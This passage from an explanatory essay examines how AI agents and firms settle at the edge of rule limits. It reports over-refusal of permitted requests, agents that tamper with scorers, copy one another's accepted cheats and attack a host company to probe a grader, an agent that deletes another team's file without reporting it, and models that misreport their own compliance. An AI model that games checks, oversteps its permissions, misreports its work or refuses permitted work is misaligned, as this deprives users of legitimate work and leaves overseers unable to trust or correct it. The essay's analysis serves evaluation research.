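Refusing permitted requests can follow from the same incentives when a model is unsure which requests are prohibited. Suppose that training gives 1 point for answering a permitted request, nothing for refusing, and −9 for answering a prohibited one. The model earns the most points on average by refusing whenever it thinks the chance that a request is prohibited is above 10 percent. If it sees 100 requests that each seem 20 percent likely to be prohibited, it refuses them all, including about 80 that were permitted. A factory that can't control its emissions precisely aims below the limit for the same reason.

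Strict graders can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four versions of common maths checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of answers mathematically identical to the official one. Training with the strictest version rewards a model for keeping to the few formats that version accepts, even though answers in many other formats would be correct.

To measure over-refusal, researchers need a set of permitted requests that resemble prohibited ones, because a model's overall refusal rate includes requests it was right to refuse. They also need to vary the wording, because a model can seem cautious with one wording and not with another. In SocioHack, models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when the prompt asked for a high score, even though their plans then exploited loopholes. They also refused direct requests far more often in the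 realistic invented settings than in the fictional versions with the same loopholes. These refusals were not over-refusals, since the requests did ask for exploits.

### Models that cross the line

AI agents also break rules outright. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

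| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little, because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times and the margins of error are wide. For Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

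A cheating rate also doesn't measure clustering among the runs without cheating. An agent that cheats in 1 percent of runs could stay just inside the limits in the other 99 percent, or stay far from them. Cheating and clustering can occur together, as in the example of the hypothetical factories, some of which stopped at the limit while others paid the fine.

Instructions reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, each with three versions of the prompt. Without a warning, 37 percent of the passes involved cheating, and removing them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 percent. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning. Some of the remaining cheating shifted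 from internet searches, which both warnings banned, to probing the systems that ran the test.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, the cheating rate was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs per model. These models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's table and were tested on different tasks, so the two sets of rates don't show a trend.

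A low cheating rate may also apply only to tasks that a model can do honestly. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests agents that use software tools, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. GPT-5 mini's lists followed the same pattern, with 59 of its 83 in the hardest quarter of the puzzles. The benchmark also found that simple changes to the test environment removed 88 percent of the cheating without lowering the agents' success rate.

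## What the pattern predicts for AI agents under a fixed rule checker

Years before anyone trained language models against automatic graders, theorists expected capable AI agents to end up at the edge of what their rules allow. Their arguments concern idealized agents that search a large set of options for the one with the highest score. Together with the one-variable model of clustering, these arguments give predictions that researchers can test on real agents.

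### Why the best score tends to lie at an extreme

In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the highest-scoring option usually lies at an extreme of what is possible, and that people often wouldn't recognize it as what they had asked for. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, learned from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that the best-scoring outcome would be a universe filled with microscopic smiley faces. To make as many faces as possible, an agent would have to make each one as small as possible, even though nobody had mentioned size.

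An agent can still go to extremes when its score is capped. Suppose someone asks an agent to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If the score rises with the amount of water, the agent floods the room. If the score is 1 for four buckets or more and 0 otherwise, the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by continually refilling the cauldron in case some of the water disappears. An agent that accepts any plan with a 99.9 percent chance of success doesn't need to flood the room, but a plan that floods it is still acceptable. A single planning step that favours some other extreme, such as using the least disk space, could then determine whether the agent floods the room.

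The cauldron example shows that edge instantiation does not always predict a cluster at the limit. If extra margin has no downside for the agent, the extreme may lie far inside the limit, as with the models that padded their explanations.

The argument assumes that some part of the agent searches for high scores, that the designer can't inspect all the options, and that the score leaves out something people care about. It also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are. On this view, an agent can understand what an instruction was meant to achieve without adopting that as its goal. Language models fit these assumptions only partly, since they start by imitating human text and learn to exploit only the grader errors they come across often enough.

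*Edge instantiation* also warns that good behaviour in a weak agent is poor evidence about a stronger one, because the stronger agent can reach extremes that the weak one could not. The train puzzles are a partial counterexample, since GPT-5 listed the trains' directions far less often than the weaker GPT-5 nano.

Stuart Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, an agent has ten hours to divide between writing code, testing it and documenting it. Its reward is the number of hours spent coding, and a checker requires at least three hours of testing. The plan with the highest reward is seven hours of coding, exactly the required three of testing, and no documentation, since documentation would take time away from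 coding.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* cautions that Russell's claim is not obviously true when an agent only has to reach plausible values rather than maximize anything. If the agent needed only four hours of coding, it would have three hours left over, and nothing would push documentation to zero.

### Blocking one strategy at a time

A designer who sees an agent do something undesirable can add a penalty for it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, another entry on the wiki, argues that the agent will then often choose the most similar strategy that escapes the penalty. Whatever made the first strategy score well probably makes similar strategies score well too.

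The argument has three preconditions. First, the agent must choose strategies based on their results, or search in some other way that can find substitutes. Second, the domain must be too complicated for the designer to list every substitute. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical that might replace a forbidden drug. Third, the agent must lack a full definition of what people value, since otherwise the designer could tell it to avoid everything harmful.

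The entry compares this to how people obey the letter of a law and move to the nearest thing it still permits, as Nvidia did when it redesigned its chips for China. In an early software case, described in a reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame and several times found a nearby alternative after the rules changed.

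The SocioHack results support the argument only in part, because rewording a scheme to fit each patch stopped working in most of the longer runs. A small simulated setting may have a limited number of substitute schemes, so patching can eventually work there. For richer domains, *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not do.

### Slack shrinks as training continues

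If an agent gains reward by moving closer to a limit, further training should reduce the margin it leaves. Training brings the agent nearer to the best permitted policy and may also help it control its results more precisely.

Suppose the limit is 100, an agent's results vary around its target with a standard deviation of 5, and the penalties allow it to exceed the limit in 1 percent of runs. The agent has to aim for about 88.4. If training cuts the standard deviation to 1, the agent can aim for 97.7 with the same rate of violations. The gap between its target and the limit falls from 11.6 to 2.3, but a checker that records only violations would show no change.

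Fan and colleagues designed their boundary-seeking method to close the gap between cost and limit. They prove that, under idealized conditions, an upper bound on this gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates, so four times as much training halves the bound. Other methods can stop well short of the limit, so the prediction holds only if the training method rewards the agent for using the room left under the limit.

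If reward kept rising during a training run while slack stayed the same, that would count against the prediction, provided the agent would have exceeded the limit without the rule. To check this, researchers would need the agent's average reward and slack at several points in training.

### The cluster moves when the limit moves

An agent trained with a cost limit of 20 should settle at a cost near 20, and the same agent trained with a limit of 30 should settle near 30. If agents trained with limits of 20, 25 and 30 all settled at 18, the limit could not be the cause. Reward might be highest at 18, or the training method might keep the agents from going higher.

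An agent can adjust to a new limit only if it learns about the change through further training or new information. Otherwise it will stay where it was, like the people who kept to the old Social Security earnings limit. Lowering a limit should also move more agents than raising it. A cut from 25 to 20 affects every agent above 20, including some that the old limit did not constrain, whereas an increase to 30 affects only agents that the old limit was holding back.

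When a rule is written in words, there may be no numerical threshold for agents to cluster near. The pattern then predicts that if a new rule prohibits an action, agents will do more of the closest permitted substitute. Researchers can test this only if they decide beforehand what counts as close.

### Losses appear in what the checker does not measure

The agent with ten hours passes its check on testing but writes no documentation. If the designer also requires an hour of documentation, the agent may spend that hour writing text that helps nobody, so the loss shifts to the quality of the documentation. Japanese carmakers similarly met their fuel-economy targets with heavier, more dangerous cars.

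An unmeasured quality should decline only where it competes with reward. Clear code, for example, may be easier to get past the tests, so training could improve clarity even if nothing measures it.

Researchers could refute the prediction by choosing several qualities that the checker doesn't measure and that take the agent time or reduce its reward, then showing that these qualities held steady as the agent's score rose. Zhang's coding experiment comes close, because weak tests inflated the training reward without making the model noticeably worse on new tasks.

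### Small changes in conditions cause breaches

In the example with a limit of 100, the agents aiming for 88.4 and 97.7 each break the rule in 1 percent of test runs, so their violation rates don't distinguish them. If conditions change after the test and add 3 to every result, the first agent will break the rule in about 4 percent of runs and the second in 75 percent.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows that the best solutions to safe reinforcement learning problems are vulnerable when an attacker alters what the agent observes. An attacker chooses the most damaging change, so ordinary changes in conditions may do less harm. The paper also shows that training can make agents more robust, so a breach is not inevitable.

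A change matters only if it pushes results towards the limit and the agent doesn't correct for it. An agent that monitors its own level could notice the extra 3 units and lower its target after a few runs. The prediction would fail if, under the same change, agents with little slack broke their limits no more often than agents with plenty.

### Copies share the same margin

A company can run thousands of copies of one model. If training left that model with little margin inside a rule's limit, a change in conditions that affects every copy can push them all over the limit together.

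Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each of which has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given week. If they fail independently, an average of five fail each week, and the chance that 20 or more fail in the same week is about one in ten million. If all 100 are copies that fail under the same conditions, and those conditions arise in one week out of twenty, the average is still five failures a week, but all 100 fail at once about two or three times a year.

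Real copies fall between these extremes, because each works on its own task and chooses its words partly at random. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies, and that safety in single agents often does not carry over to groups. In a Google DeepMind study described by the technology site tbreak, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One found a flaw in the proof checker, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the remaining problems. But other agents running the same model checked the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints.

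If failures among copies were no more correlated than failures among separately trained models facing the same conditions, the prediction would be wrong.

Correlated failure and thin margins matter for catastrophic risk because they weaken the usual protections against large accidents. A hospital or power company can cope when five of its 100 agents fail, since people and the other 95 can take over, but it may not cope when all of them fail. A second copy of the model makes a poor backup or monitor if the same conditions disable both. Small failures also normally come before large ones and give people warning, but agents with thin margins can pass every test and then fail together the first time conditions change.

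A shared breach is most dangerous when the limit has no safety margin and nobody can reverse the harm. If people set the limit far below the point where serious harm begins, 100 agents could all exceed it slightly without much damage.

### A simulation of firms that learn

In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets to test whether learning agents cluster more when a rule becomes machine-readable. Each market had 80 firms and ran for 240 periods. Firms chose among seven strategies, from exceeding the rule's requirements to openly breaking it. They learned by trial and error which strategy earned the most, and could also copy profitable competitors.

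He chose the payoffs. Ordinary compliance cost a firm 0.145 and set its target risk 0.12 below the limit. An "aggressive edge" strategy cost 0.042 and set the target 0.008 below the limit, but caused almost three times as much harm. He counted a firm as just inside the limit if its risk was at most 0.045 below it.

The simulation recorded each firm's conduct separately from the regulator's reading of it. This mattered because in an earlier version, less noisy readings could create apparent clusters even when firms had not changed their behaviour.

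He compared five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of each. Two had fixed rules, one vague and one machine-readable. The other three had machine-readable rules that changed over time. In the first of these, the regulator adjusted the limit and the number of audits in response to harm and clustering. In the second, the regulator was itself a reinforcement learner. The third randomly varied the margin that triggered an audit and added a check on harmful outcomes, without increasing the expected number of audits.

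| Regulation | Conduct just inside | Readings just inside | Conduct over the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 36.7% | 28.1% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable, fixed | 41.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, ordinary updates | 40.9% | 39.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, learning regulator | 38.2% | 37.5% | 18.5% | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable, random margins and outcome check | 38.0% | 37.3% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

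Making the rule machine-readable raised the share of firms just inside the limit by about 4 percentage points, but the share of readings there rose by 12 points. A regulator who looked only at readings would have thought behaviour had changed almost three times as much as it had.

Ordinary updates reduced harm but had no clear effect on clustering, because many firms moved to the new limit. The learning regulator did better but changed its rules far more often, which real firms would find hard to follow. Random margins and the outcome check reduced both clustering and harm, though both remained slightly higher than under the vague rule. They also raised the likelihood that firms would shift to loopholes from 11.4 to 12.6 percent.

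He then removed each measure in turn. Harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without the outcome check but only to 0.179 without the random margins, so most of the benefit came from checking for what the rule was meant to prevent. When he replaced both measures with a one-third increase in the audit rate, clustering was still 40.8 percent.

Some of the increase in clustering comes from the model's definition of "machine-readable", which includes faster adjustment, more copying and more visible enforcement as well as more accurate readings. When He made only the readings more accurate, 37.6 percent of firms were just inside the limit, compared with 41.3 percent with all the changes together. Widening the band from 0.045 to 0.08 eliminated the advantage of the random margins and outcome check.

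The simulation shows that simple learners can produce clusters under these payoffs, but not how often real firms or AI agents do so. Statistical tests across 30 runs measure only random variation within the model, so they can't show this either. The simulated firms also often broke the rules. Even with higher penalties, nearly half of them chose open noncompliance late in the runs with fixed machine-readable rules.

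### Finding the line and copying those who cross it

AI agents sometimes put considerable effort into finding out how a checker works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with the safety group Redwood Research, focusing on one week. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board and that 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

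The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Like the South African taxpayers who treated a kink as a notch, they responded to the rule they thought applied. The agents searched for the checker's limits, but the incident doesn't show them staying just inside those limits.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads once an agent has found a way past a checker. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. But the checker accepted any program that passed the visible tests.

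Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone. When lone agents were also told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they worked in teams and could see no earlier work. Telling agents what the checker accepted had a large effect even though the rule against cheating had not changed. Similarly, Colombian officials began lowering poverty scores after they received the formula used to calculate them.

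Seeing another agent's accepted cheat had a still larger effect on some models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission, but it also showed them how to pass. Vaid tried to separate these explanations by changing only the label. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that seeing a working method mattered too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, 59 cheated.

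Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall rate after three rounds at 12 percent, compared with 30 percent without them. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. But in a different experiment within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

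This is strong evidence that agents' failures can become correlated through shared work, even without a change in outside conditions. It is weaker evidence about slack, because the faulty test left no honest way to pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. The effect is not universal, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how models rank may depend on the task.

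### Agents that keep their distance

All five predictions can fail if an agent has learned what the rule is for. In the factory example, the limit was 150 units but harm began at 140. An agent that cared about avoiding the harm would stop at 140 even if the checker accepted 150, and raising the limit to 160 would not change what it does.

Uncertainty about the limit can also make an agent hold back, but only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an agent gains 1 for each unit up to 110, and the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 110. If the penalty for crossing it is 100, each extra unit above 90 adds 1 in reward and 5 in expected penalties, so the agent stops at 90. With a penalty of only 15, each extra unit adds 0.75 in expected penalties, so the agent goes all the way to 110. If the agent had known that the limit was 100, the same penalty of 15 would have stopped it there,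 since going on to 110 would gain only 10. A vague rule with a light penalty can therefore lead an agent to break a limit it would have obeyed if the rule had been clear.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, criticizes the usual approach of giving a machine a fixed, fully known objective, because people can rarely specify everything they want. He proposes instead that the machine be unsure what people want, which he argues would make it more deferential and easier to control. His earlier warning assumed that the machine treats an incomplete objective as complete, which this machine would not do. Uncertainty about a checker's cutoff is narrower and protects less, because an agent can try to find the cutoff, as the OpenAI agents did.

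Experiments could partly answer whether examples can teach a rule's purpose. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could infer unstated restrictions from enough examples of stated ones, without merely learning to manipulate the people who supply the examples. In January 2026, Anthropic revised the document that guides Claude's behaviour to explain the reasons for that behaviour. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to new situations instead of "mechanically" following specific rules.

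Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this approach in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also discussed the ethics and values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

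A different set of examples showed the model advising people about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on these examples produced the same improvement as a set of similar dilemmas 28 times the size, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. That suggests the model learned something more general than how to pass the test. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas resembling the test and almost never resorted to blackmail on it, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

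The reasons may not account for the whole effect, because the examples of advice also went through a rewriting step that improved the answers. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. The company that made the models also ran the tests. But the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the idea that further training must erode good behaviour.

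Kutasov and colleagues counted serious misconduct but did not measure how far the model stayed from a limit. A model that never blackmails anyone could still use its whole budget in a task with a cost limit. Keeping clear of one rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep clear of others. Claude Opus 5.5 copied none of the cheats in Vaid's experiments, but it cheated in some of Gray Swan's tests.

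## Testing an agent for clustering and choosing a safety margin

To find out how close an agent comes to breaking a rule, an evaluator needs a rule with a numerical limit and a log of the agent's distance from that limit in every run.

Simulated stock markets suit this kind of test because a short program can check whether each order obeys the rules. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a market for language models in *ReguSim*. Each session starts with $100,000 in cash and lasts ten days, with three decisions a day. The agent submits an order and explains it, and the simulator records both before accepting or rejecting the order. Depending on the market, the rules cap total exposure at one, two or five times the account's value. The strictest market also caps each position at 1 percent of the account.

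Luo and colleagues counted rejected orders but did not measure how close the accepted ones came to a cap, so we can't tell from their results whether the agents clustered. The example below therefore uses invented agents in a similar market, where no single stock may make up more than 20 percent of the account.

### Logging every run

The agent must have information about the limit, gain from approaching it, and be able to control how close it gets. ReguSim's standard prompt omitted the exposure cap's value, and the agents did not see their earlier messages, so they could hardly have aimed just below the cap. A test for clustering should use the fuller version of the prompt, which included the value.

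In each run, the evaluator records the largest position the agent tried to take, as a percentage of the account. It uses attempted orders because the simulator blocks any order that would exceed the limit, so the executed orders all look compliant. A simulator that trimmed large orders to fit would create a false cluster at 20 percent, as a token limit can. Runs without any orders need their own column in the log.

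The evaluator should also decide how wide a band counts as "just inside" before looking at the results, since a band chosen afterwards can make random variation look like a cluster. Here the band is the two percentage points below the limit.

### Comparing the same agent under different limits

An evaluator can remove the limit and run the agent again, which an economist studying tax returns can't do. In ReguSim, orders don't affect prices, so an agent can face the same price movements with and without a limit.

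Removing the limit is an imperfect comparison because an agent trained under a 20 percent limit may still stay within it, which would make the limit look irrelevant. The version from before training hasn't learned to do this, but it may take different positions because it is a worse trader. It therefore helps to move the limit as well, and to tell the agent about the change or retrain it.

The figures in this table are invented. Each agent completed 1,000 runs under each condition.

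| Agent and result | No limit | Limit of 20% | Limit of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: largest position 18–20% | 60 | 380 | 65 |
| A: largest position 28–30% | 40 | 5 | 225 |
| A: no orders | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| B: largest position 18–20% | 300 | 310 | 295 |
| B: largest position 28–30% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B: no orders | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| C: largest position 18–20% | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| C: largest position 28–30% | 40 | 0 | 5 |
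| C: no orders | 100 | 870 | 860 |

Agent A's runs cluster just inside the limit. With a 20 percent limit, 320 more runs fall just below 20 percent than with no limit. When the limit moves to 30 percent, that cluster disappears and a new one forms just inside the new limit, with an excess of 185 runs.

Agent B would look almost as suspicious if it were tested only under the 20 percent limit, but it chooses positions of that size even without a limit and doesn't increase them when the limit rises. If a second measurement confirms its positions, it is honestly complying with the 30 percent limit and staying well below it.

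Agent C obeys the 20 percent limit by hardly trading. In the 130 runs where it does trade under the limit, 8 percent of its largest positions are just inside it, the same share as without a limit. The agent shows no sign of clustering, but it also does very little useful work.

Chance alone could easily produce Agent B's excess of 10 runs. Small clusters take many runs to detect. If a limit raised the share of runs just inside it from 6 to 9 percent, an evaluator would need about 1,200 runs under each condition to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

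### When few rejected orders means little trading

Inactivity also affected the real results. Luo and colleagues calculated the share of orders that the simulator rejected in each session, and counted a session without orders as having no rejections. GPT-6 Astra did best by this measure, but it submitted no orders in 42.5 percent of sessions.

| Model | Orders rejected, all sessions | Sessions without orders | Orders rejected, sessions with orders |
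|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 22.8% |

Claude Fable ranks ahead of Astra in the last column, which divides the rejection rate by the share of sessions with at least one order. The gap between them is small and may be due to chance, and Kimi K3 finished only 77 percent of its sessions. Still, the best score in the first column came largely from sessions where the model did nothing. An evaluator should report how much an agent did alongside how often it broke the rules.

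### Measuring conduct a second time

The log can't show whether Agent A kept its position to 20 percent. If the rule checker doesn't count funds, the agent might have bought the rest through a fund that mostly owns the same share. The evaluator can use the trading records to add up the agent's total exposure to the share, including through funds and options. If that total is still 20 percent or less in the 380 runs, the agent took smaller positions, like the hypothetical factories that cut their emissions to the limit. If it is 30 percent in many of them, the agent only moved part of its position into holdings the checker doesn't count. Developers must keep this second calculation out of training, or the agent will have a reason to evade it too.

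The agent's own account of its compliance is a poor substitute for testing. In one ReguSim session, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4 percent, far beyond the 10 percent the rules allowed in a day. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

Such explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Claude Fable audited 128 orders that the simulator had rejected. It wrongly approved 8 of them when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. With an added instruction to check the order explicitly, it approved 2. The explanations had no clear effect on the other three models tested, but having reviewers judge an order before they read the reasons for it is an easy precaution.

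The last step is to check what the rule leaves out. An agent that holds 20 percent of its account in each of three oil companies satisfies the limit, though 60 percent of the account depends on the oil price. The evaluator should list in advance what to measure, such as trading costs, concentration in one industry and how quickly the agent could sell its holdings. The runs without a limit show whether the agent would have done as poorly on these measures anyway.

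### Calculating the margin

If an agent settles at its limit, someone has to decide how far inside the limit the agent should aim. Suppose its results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centered on its target, with a standard deviation of s. An agent that aims exactly at the limit exceeds it half the time. A margin of 1.64s lowers that to 5 percent, and a margin of 2.33s lowers it to 1 percent.

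These chances apply to a single check. An agent that makes 30 decisions in a session, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a breach, has a 26 percent chance of at least one breach. To keep the chance for the whole session at 1 percent, it needs a margin of about 3.4s.

Engineers have long had to make this calculation. Agarwal, Gano and colleagues note in *Homotopy methods for constraint relaxation in unilevel reliability based design optimization* that when a computer searches for the cheapest or best design and ignores uncertainty, it often pushes the design right up to its limits, leaving little or no room for variation in materials, manufacturing or use. Reliability-based design therefore replaces the requirement that stress stay within a limit with a maximum probability, say one in a thousand, of exceeding that limit.

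The design of two Airbus telecommunication satellites that share a rocket shows how much performance is lost with different safety margins. *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (Sapin, Cousin and colleagues, 2026) maximized the working life of one of the satellites. The best design was exactly at the limits on propellant and on the time the satellite takes to climb to its final orbit.

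| Design | Chance of exceeding the time limit | Chance of exceeding the propellant limit | Working life, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.43 |
| Margin of 1 standard deviation | 17.7% | 16.4% | 20.08 |
| Margin of 2 standard deviations | 1.5% | 1.9% | 19.74 |
| Margin of 3 standard deviations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 |
| Reliability-based design | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 |

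The normal curve predicts breaches in 50, 16, 2.3 and 0.1 percent of cases for the first four designs, close to the simulation's results. The match confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about real satellites, because Sapin and colleagues assumed that the underlying errors were normally distributed.

The widest margin shortened working life by about a year. The reliability-based method shortened it by only four months, because it estimated each candidate design's chance of failure instead of subtracting a fixed margin from the limits. But each step of the search took about 100 times as long.

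### Rare and severe failures

Assuming that errors are normally distributed works reasonably well for small, frequent breaches but poorly for rare, large ones. On an ordinary day in ReguSim, the price changes by an average of 0.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. An agent trying to stay under a 20 percent limit on 99 percent of ordinary days could let a position reach about 19.8 percent of its account. But on the fourth day of every session, the simulator adds a 15 percent jump, which would raise that position to 22.1 percent. On a normal curve fitted to the ordinary days, the jump is about 25 standard deviations from the average and should practically never happen. To stay under the limit after the jump, the position would have to start at about 17.9 percent or less.

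The same method of setting a margin can be too cautious for common failures and far too lax for rare ones. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 99 days in 100 and 10 on the remaining day, which makes the overall standard deviation 1.41. The normal formula for a 1 percent chance of a breach gives a margin of 3.3, which errors exceed on only 0.4 percent of days. The formula for a one in a million chance gives a margin of 6.7, which errors exceed about once in 400 days.

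*Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) found a similar pattern with a different cause. Engineers often use a single cautious value for a material's strength, calculated from a limited number of tests. Designs that used such a value were stronger than necessary when the target was one failure in 100, but failed orders of magnitude more often than intended when the target was one in ten million.

Testing alone can't fill the gap. Deb, Gupta and colleagues (2009) point out in *Reliability-Based Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithms* that it takes about a million samples to see a failure that happens once in a million. Even after a thousand runs without a breach, the breach rate could still be 0.3 percent. Engineers often search instead for the smallest combination of errors that would break a limit. An evaluator could similarly look for the smallest price jump that puts a trading agent over its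 limit. This finds weak points quickly, but turning the size of the smallest error into a probability of a breach again requires knowing how the errors vary.

A designer can also choose a margin without assuming a particular distribution for the errors. *Structural Reliability under Uncertainty in Moments* (Kanno, 2021) shows how to design structures when only a range for the errors' averages and variances is known, so that the chance of failure stays below its target for every distribution that fits. For a single limit, when the average and standard deviation are known, a standard inequality gives a margin that is large enough for any distribution with those values.

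| Target chance of a breach | Margin if errors are normal | Margin for errors of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64s | 4.4s |
| 1% | 2.33s | 9.9s |
| 0.1% | 3.1s | 32s |
| One in a million | 4.8s | 1,000s |

Few systems could do useful work with a margin of 1,000 standard deviations. Even that wouldn't help if conditions changed and the standard deviation from the tests no longer applied.

The probability of a breach also doesn't measure how large the breach would be. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) recommends risk measures that, unlike a simple safety factor, account for the size of a failure.

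### How organizations use up their margins

The people who run a system can also erode its safety margin. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argues that organizations tend to drift towards the edge of safe operation. He pictures a workplace as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

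People can drift this way without noticing. Hazardous plants usually have several layers of protection, so skipping one has no visible effect as long as the others work. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, separate decisions about the ship's equipment, passenger numbers, schedule and docking procedure combined to cause the accident. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see how it would combine with the others.

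The model is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly retrospective. Rasmussen relied on court reports about accidents such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such cases can't show how many organizations drifted just as far without an accident, or never drifted at all. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, which applies the idea to health care, observes that people identify the early warning signals after major accidents. The signals may have looked much less clear beforehand.

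*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that the pressures Rasmussen describes would produce the drift, but not that they are as strong in real companies as in the simulation.

There is better evidence that financial pressure can make work less safe. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that American companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts recorded more injuries than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The difference was roughly 12 percent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary of the study, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). The difference was smaller where injuries cost companies more in workers' compensation and where unions were strong. The extra injuries coincided with cuts in discretionary spending and higher output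 per worker.

These companies clustered just past a profit target, and part of the loss fell on something the target did not measure. But the study compares companies that may differ in other ways, and it does not follow any one company as it drifts towards a disaster.

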